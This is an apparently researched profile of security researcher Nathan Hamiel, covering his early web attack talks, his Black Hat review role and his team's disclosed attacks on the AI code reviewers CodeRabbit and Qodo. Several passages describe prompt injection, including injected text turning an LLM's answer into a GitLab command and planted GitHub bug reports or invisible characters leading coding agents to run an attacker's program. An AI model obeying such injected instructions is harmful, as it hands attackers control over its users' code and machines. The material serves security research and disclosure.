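# Nathan Hamiel: his career in security research and his path to writing about AI

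## Who is Nathan Hamiel, and what did he work on before AI?

Nathan Hamiel is a security researcher who looks for ways to attack software, in recent years mostly software that uses AI. He leads research at Kudelski Security, the cybersecurity division of the Swiss Kudelski Group. The company's conference page, *Black Hat USA 2026*, gives his title as Senior Director of Research. He also heads the AI, machine learning and data science track on the review board of the Black Hat security conferences and writes Perilous Tech, a sceptical blog about technology.

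Hamiel's field is application security, the work of finding and preventing flaws in software rather than in networks or hardware. He called himself an offensive security researcher in an interview with The AI Summit, *Industry Veteran Nathan Hamiel Discusses AI Security Challenges and Opportunities* (2025). Offensive security means testing systems by attacking them, with permission or under disclosure rules, so that someone can fix the flaws. Testers examine the attack surface, which is every point where an attacker could try to get into a system or influence it, from a login form to a comment box. One of the worst flaws they can find is remote code execution (RCE), which lets an attacker run their own program on someone else's computer. Researchers usually report such a flaw privately to the software's maker and publish it after there has been time for a fix, a practice called coordinated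 disclosure.

Hamiel's later work discusses large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained to predict text. LLMs can answer questions, write code and, when connected to tools, take actions. His later work also discusses prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in an LLM's input to make it follow the attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. *Reducing The Impact of Prompt Injection Attacks Through Design* (Hamiel, 2023) gives a toy example in which an application asks an LLM whether a piece of text contains the word "attack". The text does contain the word, but it also contains an injected instruction that makes the LLM answer "False".

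Black Hat's *Nathan Hamiel*, a 2024 speaker biography, credits Hamiel with over 20 years of work for customers, and the 2025 interview credits him with nearly 25 years in security, which puts his start around 2000. He told the interviewer there was "no AI per se" in the field then. Machine learning came later, mostly for defensive jobs like spotting malware or odd log entries.

The speaker notes for *Satan is on my Friends list* (Hamiel and Moyer, 2008) list Hamiel as a senior consultant at Idea Information Security, an associate professor at the University of Advancing Technology and the founder of the Hexagon Security Group. He had already spoken at several hacker conferences, but this talk is the one he still cites.

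### MySpace and the same-origin policy

Hamiel gave the talk with Shawn Moyer, another security consultant, at Black Hat in Las Vegas on 7 August 2008, and again the next day at DEF CON, the hacker conference that follows it. The talk was about using social networks to launch attacks. Most of the examples came from MySpace, then one of the biggest networks. According to VentureBeat, they chose MySpace because it had the most complete set of OpenSocial features. OpenSocial was a shared standard for small applications that outside developers wrote and users added to their profiles.

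The problem with MySpace involved the same-origin policy, a rule that every web browser enforces. Under this policy, a script from one site cannot read pages or data belonging to another. An "origin" is, roughly, a site's domain name together with the protocol and port. Without the rule, a page open in one tab could read the webmail open in another. Hamiel and Moyer used two limits of the policy. First, it restricts reading much more than sending, so a page can include an image from any site and the browser will request it. Second, it separates sites by domain, so it doesn't isolate two programs on the same domain from each other.

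MySpace let users put images hosted on outside servers in the comments they left on each other's profiles. An attacker could post a comment containing an invisible, one-pixel image. When a victim's browser requested the image, the attacker's server redirected it to a MySpace address that performed an action, such as adding a friend. The browser followed the redirect and attached the victim's login cookie, as browsers then did for any request to a site, so MySpace carried out the action as if the victim had clicked a button. This attack is called cross-site request forgery (CSRF), and it requires no JavaScript.

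The Los Angeles Times' *Social networking sites attract friends, but also enemies* (2008) described two of the demonstrations, a comment that logged people out as soon as they viewed it and a comment that forced someone to become the attacker's friend. InternetNews' *Satan Is Still on My Friends List* reported that the logout code ran again when the victim tried to delete the comment, which made it hard to remove. Site operators knew about CSRF and used secret tokens to protect functions that looked valuable, such as account changes. Hamiel and Moyer (2008), in *Satan Is On My Friends List*, pointed out that logging out and, apparently, adding friends had been left unprotected. Hamiel argued that forged friend requests mattered because people on these sites valued friends, and a big network made a fake profile look legitimate.

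Applications were the more serious problem. An OpenSocial application could run whatever code its developer liked, with little or no vetting. MySpace kept these applications on a separate domain, which gave the main site some protection, but because they shared that domain, the browser didn't isolate them from each other. A line in the slides read, "Any app can attack another app (same domain)." If someone installed a harmless quiz and a malicious application, the malicious one could try to get the user's data from the quiz.

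OpenSocial also had a function that let applications get around the browser's same-origin policy by fetching outside content through MySpace's server. Hamiel and Moyer found that the server would relay requests even for people with no application and no developer account. An attacker could therefore send traffic through MySpace so that it appeared to come from a MySpace address.

Hamiel and Moyer then broke some real applications. They recovered people's answers to a poll about sexual positions and got into an application for "secret" communication. An application for sending kisses had more protection. It used signed requests, which should let a server verify where a message comes from, but tampering still worked. The request on their slide carries the sender's and recipient's identities as ordinary, readable parameters. Hamiel and Moyer's own test application logged out anyone who looked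 at a profile for seven seconds.

A good part of the talk concerned deception rather than code. With permission from Marcus Ranum, a well-known security executive, Hamiel and Moyer spent about three hours building a false LinkedIn profile for him out of press releases and articles. Within a day the profile had more than 50 connections, including several heads of security. InternetNews reported that it also fooled Ranum's sister. Moyer argued that attacks on social networks work far better when they combine a technical trick with this sort of deception, since people will click on a message from a friend that they would ignore from a stranger. Criminals were using similar methods. eWeek noted that on the day of the talk the security company Sophos described messages on Facebook walls that led users to a fake video and a Trojan horse.

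Hamiel and Moyer counted as many as 60 flaws, none of them a "zero-day", a flaw unknown to the maker. Many were features working as documented, for which they coined the word "featurebilities". These are harder to remove than bugs because people have built things that depend on them. Hamiel and Moyer used harmless payloads, largely against their own fake accounts, so the talk is good evidence that the attacks were possible, but not of how often anyone used them. MySpace had some defences, including a warning when users left the site and a blacklist of malicious links.

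Their advice had a similar problem. In their slides, they told networks to "kill external content", cut back what applications could do and stop making security measures optional. They dismissed Caja, a system for making applications' JavaScript safer, as irrelevant if developers could choose not to use it. Hamiel was milder in his interview with VentureBeat. He said that cutting off outside photos and videos was not the answer, and that a network could instead allow links only to established photo-sharing sites. This was probably more realistic, since people came to the networks to share such things.

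He and Moyer presented a sequel, "Fail 2.0", in early 2009. There Hamiel broadened his point, saying, "Any application can be used to attack other applications", as quoted in CIO's *Slapped in the Facebook*.

### Forged requests and the tools to test for them

The standard defence against CSRF was a token, a secret value that a site puts into each form or link. The site rejects any request without the token, and an attacker cannot know the value because they cannot read the victim's pages. In a talk and companion paper at Black Hat in July 2009, Hamiel and Moyer set out to show that this defence was often inadequate, although many developers considered it sufficient.

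Hamiel and Moyer (2009), in *Dynamic Cross-Site Request Forgery*, worked through the case of a site that puts the token in the page's address:

1. The victim, logged in to the site, is on a page whose address ends in, say, "token=765234".
2. The page links to the attacker's server, or includes an image from it. The browser makes the request and sends along the address of the page it came from, the so-called referrer.
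3. The attacker's server reads the token out of the referrer and builds a new request with the same token and an action of the attacker's choosing.
4. It answers the browser with a redirect to that request. The browser follows, attaches the victim's cookies, and the site receives a valid token in a valid session.

The forgery is called "dynamic" because it is different for each victim. Some sites made the attack even easier by not tying tokens to a particular user, so an attacker could get a valid token of their own and put it in the victim's request.

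Hamiel and Moyer did not present the idea as new. Pete Watkins had described the referrer trick in the 2001 post that coined the term CSRF, and they traced the underlying problem to Norm Hardy's "confused deputy" of 1988: a program that an outsider can get to use someone else's authority on the outsider's behalf. They also granted that tokens were a sound defence if they were long, random, single-use and specific to one session. *Weaponizing the Web* (Hamiel and Moyer, 2009) added automation by releasing MonkeyFist, a small Python web server that checked where each visitor came from and assembled the matching forgery on the spot. In one demonstration, it made an anonymous edit to Wikipedia after fetching the timestamps and session values required for each edit. This put nobody's account at risk and mainly showed that requiring unique values did not stop the tool. Dark Reading's *Researchers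 release tool that automates cross-site request forgery attacks* (2009) described a demonstration closer to real harm, in which a hidden form submission reset a user's password on Newsweek's website and then sent the user to a YouTube video.

The talk's wider complaint was about "shared exposure". Websites had begun to include each other's content through feeds, "Digg this" buttons and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let programs call on each other. Each addition brought in somebody else's flaws. In the talk's neatest example, an article about HTML injection (planting code in a web page) itself spread an HTML injection through the New York Times' aggregated content.

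Hamiel's next two talks were about better tools for testing such tangled applications. By the summer of 2010 he had moved to FishNet Security, a larger consultancy, as a principal consultant in its application security practice, while keeping his university post. In *Constricting the Web*, Wielgoszewski and Hamiel (2010) argued that testers should write their own clients and test cases in Python, because ready-made tools ran canned tests that missed whatever was peculiar to an application. Marcin Wielgoszewski, his co-speaker, was a security engineer at Gotham Digital Science. Hamiel contributed pywebfuzz to this kind of work, a Python module for "fuzzing", which means feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks. The PyPI page for *Py3webfuzz*, a successor based on pywebfuzz, describes a library of ready test values and generators that a tester can call from a script.

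In August 2011 Hamiel returned to Black Hat with three FishNet colleagues, Gregory Fleischer, Justin Engler and Seth Law. In *Smartfuzzing The Web*, Hamiel, Fleischer and Engler (2011) placed the most useful testing between full automation and purely manual testing. They also discussed the tokens from 2009 again, this time as an obstacle for testers. If a site issues a new token with every page and a scanner replays one recorded request a few hundred times with different inputs, only the first attempt may be valid. The site rejects the rest before they reach the code under test, so the scanner can report no problems even though it has tested almost nothing.

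In Dark Reading's *Researchers Launch Tool To Close The Development-Testing Gap* (2011), Hamiel said, "At the end of the day, tools don't find vulnerabilities. People do." All four speakers were software-testing consultants, so they had an interest in that conclusion, but the token problem they pointed out is real. Their remedy was RAFT (Response Analysis and Further Testing), which they released as open-source software. Its built-in web browser let it follow applications that did much of their work on the user's machine. It also converted the output of a tester's own scripts into a common format for analysis, so a tester could write a script for one odd case without also writing a program to interpret the results. By 2025, Hamiel was taking an interest in experiments that used AI to look for flaws in source code.

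### To Kudelski Security

Hamiel later held leadership posts at FishNet and at Optiv, another security company. In July 2018 Kudelski Security (2018) announced that he was joining as Director of Research & Advisory Services, to keep its research close to what the industry needed. By then he had been on the Black Hat review board for more than nine years, so he began judging other people's talks at about the time he was giving these talks.

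Much of Hamiel's early work concerns software that treats data as instructions. A comment on a MySpace profile page should have been only text to read, but it could carry a command that the reader's browser executed with the reader's authority. Prompt injection is the same kind of flaw, although Hamiel cited his 2008 MySpace talk in his May 2023 post on prompt injection to make a different point, that one application should not be able to reach another's data or functions. Older flaws of this kind can be fixed, at least in principle. To prevent SQL injection, in which an attacker smuggles database commands into a form field, a developer can send the command and the data separately. An LLM takes in the developer's instructions and the user's text together, and Hamiel judged that there is "no good way to separate the user input and the instruction input".

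## What does he do at Kudelski Security and at Black Hat?

Kudelski Security, which Hamiel joined in 2018, is the second largest of the Kudelski Group's three businesses. The group earns most of its revenue from digital security, chiefly technology that protects pay television and streaming from piracy. According to Kudelski Group's *2026 Half Year Results* (2026), the cybersecurity business took in $45.1 million in the first half of 2026, a little over a quarter of the group's revenue and 8.9% less than a year before. It sells companies advice and managed detection and response, a service in which Kudelski's staff watch a customer's systems for attacks and respond to them. Orders for both were growing. The group attributed a 24% rise in advisory orders partly to "AI native cybersecurity services", but according to Kudelski Group's *Interim Report 2026* (2026), the rise was also measured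 against a weak first half of 2025.

### The research team

Hamiel leads the fundamental and applied research team at Kudelski Security. The team is part of the Innovation group, which works on the company's future products and services. The company's staff page lists his fields as advanced cryptography, AI, blockchain security, privacy engineering, and "emerging and disruptive technologies". He also runs research for the company as a whole, which his 2024 Black Hat biography describes as "connecting the dots between the various business units". The team therefore has a commercial purpose, even when it presents its results in public talks or releases them as free software.

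Some of the work has nothing to do with AI. Nils Amiet, a researcher on the team, helped to build a "massively distributed system for breaking RSA public keys", according to Kudelski Security's *Nils Amiet*. RSA is a widely used form of encryption in which each public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who works out the primes can also work out the private key. The system spreads that work over many computers. Amiet also wrote fuzzomatic, an open-source program that uses AI to fuzz software written in the Rust programming language. Hamiel had built a similar tool years earlier, a Python module for fuzzing websites.

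A summary on the technology news site Slashdot mistakenly gave Hamiel the title of lead prototyping engineer, which is Amiet's job. Hamiel is the senior director of research, and Kudelski Security's staff page still listed him as such in February 2026.

### How Black Hat chooses its talks

Black Hat holds conferences in Las Vegas, London and several other places. Its main talks are the Briefings, and researchers compete to give them. In SiliconANGLE's *How peer review keeps Black Hat's global stage credible* (2026), Black Hat's president, Suzy Pallett, said that it received thousands of submissions that year and that a review board separate from the event's organisers must approve every talk.

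Black Hat (2011) announced its first review board on 19 May 2011 and named Hamiel, then at FishNet, as a member. The announcement said the board had sixteen members but listed seventeen. Their job was to advise on the conference's direction, help review submissions and keep up contacts with researchers. In July 2018, however, Kudelski Security said he had served for more than nine years, which would mean he started in 2009. He may have reviewed talks before the board formally existed, or the company may have miscounted. By 2024 Black Hat listed more than 60 people on the board for the Las Vegas conference alone.

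Researchers apply to speak at Black Hat by filling in a long form. For the December 2026 London conference, Black Hat (2026) asked for a detailed outline, three things the audience would learn and an estimate of how much of the material was new. Anyone presenting a new flaw had to explain whether they had told the product's maker and whether a patch was available. Applicants could use an LLM to edit their own writing, but Black Hat banned LLM-generated text.

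Reviewers check each submission for originality, expertise and accuracy. According to Black Hat's *Call for Papers*, they often ask the researchers questions, for instance about an audacious claim. Each reviewer works on particular tracks, subject areas such as malware or cryptography. In *How to Become a Black Hat Speaker*, Berta, a reviewer herself, advises applicants to choose the track carefully if they want experts in the subject to read their proposal. She adds that most proposals arrive at the last minute, which leaves the board two or three weeks to read them.

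A track lead looks after one of these subject areas. Adam Shostack, who joined the board at the same time as Hamiel, leads the track on people and their decisions. In *Blackhat and Human Factors*, he calls himself "responsible for" the track and mentions a recent change to its description to include interesting uses of generative AI. Black Hat's 2026 guide for applicants does not cover how much a lead's opinion counts compared with those of the other reviewers.

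### The AI track

The AI track began in 2020. Justine Bone, one of its reviewers that year, called it "a new track" in Black Hat's *Fast Chat with Justine Bone* and said it had received more submissions than any other. It is unclear when Hamiel became its lead. His 2019 biography in Black Hat's *Regional Review Board* describes him only as a member who evaluates research, but by August 2024 Black Hat was calling him the track's lead.

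In October 2023, after excitement about LLMs had brought in many applicants new to the subject, Hamiel (2023) explained in *Black Hat AI Track Submissions* that AI had to be the main subject of a talk. If someone analyzes a piece of malware and happens to use machine learning, the talk belongs in the malware or reverse engineering track. A talk about how to use AI for reverse engineering in general would suit the AI track.

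He had spent much of that summer's conference asking attendees what they wanted, and most wanted something they could use. He therefore asked applicants what people would do after hearing the talk. If the answer was to spend months on research and publish a paper with slightly better results, the talk was a poor fit. He gave attacks on image-recognition systems as an example of the gap between universities and industry. Academics had devised many such attacks and defences, but companies had paid little attention because the problem didn't affect most of them.

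He also wanted enough detail for others to reproduce the work. He wrote that researchers who had to keep the details confidential should reconsider applying, because their proposal would look "more like a sales pitch". The lack of measurements seems to have bothered him most. He was "honestly a bit shocked" that many people had written that they used LLMs for some task without reporting how well it worked or how it compared with older methods. A failed experiment could still make a good talk if others could learn from it.

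The AI talks in recent programmes give an idea of what the reviewers accept, although some may have come in through other tracks. tl;dr sec's *Every AI Talk from BSidesLV and BlackHat USA 2024* includes one by Hillai Ben-Sasson and Sagi Tzadik of the cloud security company Wiz. They used malicious AI models to attack services that run models for many customers, including Hugging Face and Replicate, and were able to reach other customers' private models, data and prompts. Bill Demirkapi of Microsoft showed how to train LLMs further on a company's own data so that they could help with the many flaw reports it receives, for example by predicting how severe a flaw is. Another talk was about whether prompt injection legally counts as hacking.

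Wiz returned in 2025 to present a flaw in the Nvidia Container Toolkit, which lets software running in isolated packages use Nvidia's chips. According to SiliconANGLE's *Bad code, malicious models and rogue agents* (2025), the flaw potentially exposed customer data and models in 37% of cloud environments, and Nvidia fixed it. Conference Intel's *Black Hat USA 2025* lists a talk on a problem with AI agents that look for flaws. Real flaws are rare, so even a fairly accurate agent can raise mostly false alarms. If an agent checks 1,000 pieces of code, only one of which has a flaw, and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it produces about ten false alarms for one real find.

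In *AI Agents Take Center Stage at Black Hat USA 2026*, Rousseau (2026) counted 35 of the 121 Las Vegas Briefings, nearly 29%, as relevant to AI security. She wrote it for Straiker, an AI security company, and her count includes talks on attacks carried out with the help of LLMs, so it doesn't measure the size of the track. Most of the talks from 2024 and 2025 fit Hamiel's criteria because they describe an attack on a real product or a method that a security team could copy. He is one of several reviewers who choose the talks.

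### His own sessions and the AI Summit

Hamiel also appeared on stage in 2024, in a session on AI safety with Amanda Minnich of Microsoft, Nikki Pope of NVIDIA and Mikel Rodriguez of Google DeepMind. In the abstract, which tl;dr sec reprints, the panel argued that AI safety covers harm from systems already in use, such as opaque algorithms that make critical decisions, as well as the threat to humanity's survival that many people associate with the term. The panel also argued that the companies deploying these systems are responsible for the harm they cause.

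That year's conference also included the first AI Summit at Black Hat, a day of keynotes and panels about practical uses of AI. Black Hat (2024) ran it with The AI Summit, an existing conference series, and reported that it sold out in advance. The Summit is separate from the Briefings and has its own advisory board, which suggests themes and speakers, according to The AI Summit's *Advisory Board*. Hamiel was on the board in 2025. He told The AI Summit that he wanted attendees to leave with "a better understanding of where things actually are", and said they would learn more from people struggling with the same problems than from social media or marketing.

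The introduction to that interview mistakenly calls him track lead for the Summit. Both Kudelski Security and Black Hat say he is track lead on the review board.

On 5 August 2025 he was on a 25-minute Summit panel with Jess Burn, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, and Apostol Vassilev, who supervises a research team at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They discussed the real risks of AI and how to defend against them. SiliconANGLE quoted Vassilev but not Hamiel. Vassilev said of the security company Coalfire's recently reported attempts to hack applications built on AI agents, "There was a success rate of 100%." He advised companies to give agents access only to data and systems they were "willing to live without".

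Over the next two days, Hamiel held a public conversation with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and gave a talk with Amiet on their attacks on AI developer tools. He also spent an hour meeting attendees as a member of the review board.

It is less clear what part he has in the 2026 conference, or whether he kept his advisory seat. Black Hat (2026) scheduled another AI Summit for 4 August but did not mention him when it announced the rest of the programme.

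### Judging and speaking at the same conference

Hamiel sits on the board that helps choose talks for Black Hat, where he also speaks and his employer, Kudelski Security, looks for customers. In 2025 the company had a booth in the exhibition hall and advertised it on the same page as his sessions, with an invitation to book a meeting. He has been both a judge and a speaker since the board began. Less than three months after Black Hat named him to it in 2011, he presented RAFT there with colleagues from FishNet.

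Speakers get little direct payment. In 2021 Black Hat offered them a conference pass, plus an economy flight and three hotel nights for one person per team. The publicity from a talk is worth much more, both to the speaker and to the company listed with them. Board members can also read other people's submissions, which can include competitors' unpublished work.

Black Hat has some safeguards against commercial influence. It does not sell places in the Briefings, and applicants must declare whether their employer offers related products or services and explain how they will stay neutral. The board's size also limits any one member's influence. Hamiel's position is common there. Ptacek, another reviewer, wrote that most of the reviewers had spoken at Black Hat themselves. This is hard to avoid because the people best able to judge security research are usually doing some of their own. Academic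 journals have the same problem and usually handle it by not letting reviewers judge their own papers or those of close colleagues.

Black Hat does not appear to publish any such rule for board members, and its 2026 guide for applicants contains none. SecTor, a security conference that Black Hat also runs, says its advisory board has no financial interest in the event and disregards an applicant's employer. This general assurance would not require anyone to step aside.

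There is no evidence that Hamiel has judged his own proposals or favoured those of his colleagues, but his 2023 advice shows how close a reviewer can be to the research. He picked Sylvain Pelissier's talk on breaking a product's "AES-1024 Military Grade Encryption" as a model for applicants because, he explained, he had known about the research from the beginning. He was open about the connection but didn't say what it was.

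Kudelski Security sells security advice, so it gains when its customers worry about AI. In Kudelski Group's interim report, its chairman, André Kudelski, predicted that AI would increase the overall risk of attacks over time. According to the group's *Kudelski Security Joins CrowdStrike Project QuiltWorks* (2026), the division has since joined another security company's project to speed up fixes in response to "Frontier AI Risk". But Kudelski Security also sells detection services that it advertises as AI-powered, and for those it needs customers to trust AI. Hamiel's warnings about flaws in AI products help the company sell advice but may well make its detection services harder to sell.

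## What did his team find when it attacked AI developer tools?

Hamiel and Nils Amiet presented their attacks on AI developer tools at Black Hat in Las Vegas on 7 August 2025, in a talk called "Hack to the Future: Owning AI-Powered Tools with Old School Vulns". These tools use an LLM to write, review or document code, and they often have access to the online repositories where customers keep their code and its history. Hamiel and Amiet obtained secret keys from the makers of two such tools. At least one of those keys would have let them change code belonging to tens of thousands of customers.

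According to SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025), the research began with PR-Agent, a code reviewer that Kudelski's developers were using. Amiet's *Careful Where You Code* (2024) described two flaws in it. Its maker, CodiumAI, soon renamed itself Qodo and the tool Qodo Merge. In December 2024 Amiet spoke about the flaws at 38C3, a hacker congress in Hamburg, and afterwards someone asked him whether he had looked at CodeRabbit, another AI code reviewer. Within a month he had found a worse flaw in CodeRabbit.

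It is unclear how many tools the team tested. Hamiel (2025), in *Hack To The Future Slides And Content*, gives no number, and Amiet's write-ups cover only CodeRabbit and Qodo. Other vendors never answered the team's reports, and Amiet wrote in August 2025 that their products were still vulnerable. He didn't name them, which protects their customers but also means nobody can tell from the research how common such flaws are.

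Amiet seems to have done most of the hands-on work on these two products. He wrote the posts about them and describes finding the flaws himself. Hamiel leads the team, and press reports of the talk mostly credit him with the general argument and Amiet with the details of the attacks. In *LLMs + Coding Agents = Security Nightmare*, Marcus and Hamiel credit both men with the CodeRabbit attack. They explain that Hamiel wanted such demonstrations because he had been warning about these risks for two years and had learned that security people take a warning seriously once someone has carried out the attack on a real product.

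### CodeRabbit

CodeRabbit reviews pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Customers install it on GitHub, a website that hosts repositories, and it uses an LLM to comment on each new pull request with a summary and a list of possible problems. CodeRabbit also runs dozens of conventional code checkers made by other people, and the attack used one of these.

The checker was Rubocop, which looks for mistakes in programs written in the Ruby language. Rubocop reads its settings from a file, which can name an extension, extra Ruby code for Rubocop to load and run. This documented feature is harmless when programmers check their own projects on their own machines. But CodeRabbit took the settings file from the customer's repository, so whoever submitted the code could also choose what Rubocop ran. In *How We Exploited CodeRabbit*, Amiet (2025) describes signing up for a free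 trial and submitting a pull request that contained a settings file and his own extension, which CodeRabbit's server then ran.

CodeRabbit normally ran such programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can reach little of value, but Rubocop was running outside it. Amiet's program could therefore read the server's environment variables, settings that included passwords and keys, and send them to him. He received the login for CodeRabbit's database, keys for its OpenAI and Anthropic accounts, and the private key of its GitHub app. While the server ran his code, CodeRabbit posted its usual AI review of the pull request, which warned that the code was a critical security risk.

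The private key mattered most because CodeRabbit's app used the same one for every customer. A customer who installs a GitHub app tells GitHub which repositories the app may use and what it may do there. CodeRabbit's app had permission to read and change code. To work on a repository, the app signs a request with its private key, and GitHub returns a temporary access token for that customer's repositories. Anyone with the key could ask GitHub for a list of the app's installations and then for a token to any of them, including their private repositories. The tokens expired quickly, but the holder of the key could request more.

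An attacker could have used this access to copy private code or replace a project's official downloads with malware. Replacing the downloads would have been a supply chain attack, which reaches people through software they already trust, and it could have affected people who had never heard of CodeRabbit.

Amiet put the number of installations on GitHub at over 80,000. Each one belongs to a person or organisation that may have given the app access to a single repository or to all of them. The "1M repositories" in the title of his post comes from CodeRabbit's website, and he thought it probably included repositories on other platforms, such as GitLab, that the GitHub key would not open. In their essay, Marcus and Hamiel mention access to "over a million GitHub repositories", which is more than the evidence supports.

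The team didn't try to find out the real number. They listed a few directories on the server, read a couple of files, and looked up a couple of installations to confirm that the key worked. They also listed CodeRabbit's own private repositories, since the company used its product on its own code. Going through every installation would have taken thousands of requests in CodeRabbit's name, and Amiet didn't want to risk disrupting the service for its customers.

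He reported the flaw on 24 January 2025. According to *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025), a post by CodeRabbit's chief executive, the company switched Rubocop off within an hour, replaced the exposed keys within three hours and moved Rubocop into the sandbox within twelve. Amiet's timeline says CodeRabbit confirmed the fix on 30 January, so the company may have taken a few days to tell him. CodeRabbit found no other service outside the sandbox and no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data, although outsiders cannot check either finding. It published its account on 19 August, the same day as Amiet's post and almost seven months after the repair.

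Amiet praised the company's speed. He advised others to assume that an external code checker will eventually run hostile code, and therefore to isolate it, keep secrets away from it and restrict where it can send data.

### Qodo

Qodo took much longer to fix its flaws. Qodo Merge carries out commands that people type in pull request comments. One command sends a question to the LLM, and Amiet found that he could use prompt injection, wording the question so that the LLM's answer was itself a command to GitLab. Qodo Merge posted the answer with its own permissions, so an outsider could approve a proposed change, though not merge it into the project.

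The other flaw didn't depend on the LLM. A comment could also change Qodo Merge's settings, including the address where it sent its GitHub credentials, so an outsider could redirect them to their own server. Qodo's installation guide recommended giving the tool write access, and in projects that followed the guide, the outsider could use the stolen credentials to change the code. *AI Meets Git* (Amiet, 2024) lists affected projects, including an official repository of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and open-source software for self-driving vehicles.

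Amiet first contacted the company in July 2024. A developer gave him the address of the person in charge of security, who never replied. He published the flaws at the end of August, and they were still there on the day of his Hamburg talk. One of his slides read, "Changing your product and company's name is not a valid patching strategy." Qodo later said it regretted "misalignments in response timelines" and had set up a dedicated security contact.

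Qodo's first fix was a list of settings that comments could not change. Amiet had recommended such a list, but it didn't work. The software library that handled the settings also evaluated small expressions inside their values. *How We Exploited Qodo* (Amiet, 2026) explains how he used this to get around the list and then an extended version of it.

He next tried Qodo Merge Pro, the version that Qodo runs for its customers. He used the same library feature to copy the server's environment variables into an ordinary setting, then asked the tool to display its settings. The reply contained an administrator key to Qodo's account at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Qodo acknowledged this flaw in April 2025 and released a fix the next day.

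In September, after the Black Hat talk, Amiet reported another flaw, which let him run his own program on the production server. He found the same AWS key there, still valid and with its administrator rights intact. This time Qodo replaced the key, and by October 2025 the company had fixed all the flaws.

Qodo told Amiet that the key belonged to a development environment with no customer data. He replied with the names of machines and secrets in the account, several of which contained "prod", which usually means production. Qodo said they were misnamed. Outsiders can't determine who was right, but the September flaw was serious either way, because the production server could access customers' code and the product had over 15,000 installations. Qodo's *Our response to a recent vulnerability disclosure* doesn't name Kudelski but appears to concern this case. It confirms a remote code execution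 flaw and says that the researcher accessed "sensitive credentials". Qodo found no sign that anyone had misused the flaw, and said it was hiring full-time application security staff.

### Is AI security just application security?

Shortly before the talk, Hamiel told The AI Summit, "Most of AI security is just application and product security." He reasoned that a model does nothing until someone builds it into an application, and that the risks arise there. He said "pretty much all" of the team's attacks worked without prompt injection, and that old flaws were "back with a vengeance".

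CodeRabbit is Hamiel's best example. Amiet's attack would have worked the same way if the service had used only conventional checkers and no LLM. SC Media suggested that malicious prompts could have played a part, but Amiet's write-up describes none. Rubocop's extensions are also a good example of what Hamiel and Moyer called "featurebilities" in their MySpace talk. Most of the Qodo flaws were ordinary too, with the exception of the GitLab attack.

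Criminals have also used ordinary methods against AI products. Fortune (2025) reported that several groups had exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, to steal credentials and install malware. The flaw let them inject code without logging in. Axios' *AI accounts become the new attack surface* (August 2026) described a criminal group that got access to a company's AI account and sent nearly 200,000 requests through it in two minutes. The OpenAI and Anthropic keys on CodeRabbit's server might have allowed the same kind of abuse.

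Hamiel thinks the AI boom matters because it makes companies careless. At Black Hat he called AI developer tools "RCE as a service", since many of them run outside code as part of their normal work. He found it "very surreal" that people praised these products while also praising CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, for promoting programming languages that prevent many RCE flaws. Under an old security rule called "least privilege", a program should have only the access it needs. According to an account of the talk by ReversingLabs, a software security company, the default for AI is often "most privilege" instead. Qodo's administrator key fits that description. But neither Amiet's posts nor the reports of the talk compare these products with similar ones that don't use AI, so the findings cannot show that AI companies are more careless than other software makers. The team was also looking for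 old flaws, so it is less surprising that it found them.

Hamiel also complained that generative AI is "over-scoped". "The same AI that answers questions about Shakespeare is helping you develop code," he said. He argued that this generality enlarges the attack surface, and he would prefer specialised models. He may be right about LLMs, but CodeRabbit is poor evidence for it, because Rubocop would still have been outside the sandbox even with a model limited to Ruby.

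A talk at the same conference the day before is harder to reconcile with his thesis. In *From Prompts to Pwns* (2025), Becca Lynch and Rich Harang, who test AI systems at the chipmaker Nvidia, demonstrated attacks, most of which relied on prompt injection. They described a three-step pattern in which untrusted text enters a system, an LLM or something equally easy to manipulate processes it, and the result goes to a tool that acts on it.

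In one of their examples, an attacker posts a bug report on a public GitHub project that includes instructions to download and run a program. When a developer asks an AI agent to help with the project's open bug reports, the agent reads the attacker's report and may follow its instructions, running the program on the developer's machine. In another, they hid instructions for the coding tool Cursor in characters that people cannot see but an LLM can read.

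Both examples work without a programming mistake like CodeRabbit's. A coding agent is supposed to read bug reports and run commands, so its maker cannot fix the problem just by moving one misplaced program into a sandbox. Amiet had noticed the same difficulty in 2024 with Qodo Merge, which has to put the user's question into a prompt to answer it. Amiet thought a filter would make prompt injection harder but probably not stop it completely.

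Lynch and Harang still agreed with much of Hamiel's argument. They wrote on one slide that most AI flaws need "normal" ones before they do damage, and on another that "LLM-powered software is still software." Their example was PandasAI, a programming library that turns questions about data into Python code and runs it. CERT Coordination Center's *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025) warned that a malicious question could lead to remote code execution. The attack relied on prompt injection, but a sandbox would limit the damage, as it would have at CodeRabbit. Hamiel didn't dismiss prompt injection. He told The AI Summit that people in security had little experience of systems that an outsider can persuade to do things their developers never wanted. His thesis is therefore more convincing as advice about defence than as an account of how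 attackers get in.

Research from 2026 supports both sides. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the security company Novee showed how a single untrusted GitHub issue (a bug report or request) could compromise the agents' automated development work. The flaws could let an attacker steal credentials or run code. Like Nvidia's example, the attack starts with text that an outsider can post. But *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, from Expert Insights, traces the flaws to an underlying mistake in which one part of the product marked something as safe and a later part relied on that decision with more authority than the first had allowed for. This is close to the "confused deputy" problem of 1988, which Hamiel and Moyer had cited in their 2009 talk on forged web requests. Novee found the flaws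 in the three companies' own repositories, with the agents on their default settings, so the companies could not blame customers for a bad setup.

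## How did he come to write about AI, and what does he argue?

Hamiel was writing about LLMs for Kudelski Security by March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. In *Misconceptions and Realities of ChatGPT and Cybersecurity*, Hamiel (2023) complained of "circular reporting", in which people who had never used ChatGPT repeated each other's claims about it until the claims looked like a consensus. But he called himself "tech agnostic" and was optimistic about machine learning in security, where there is far more data than people can read.

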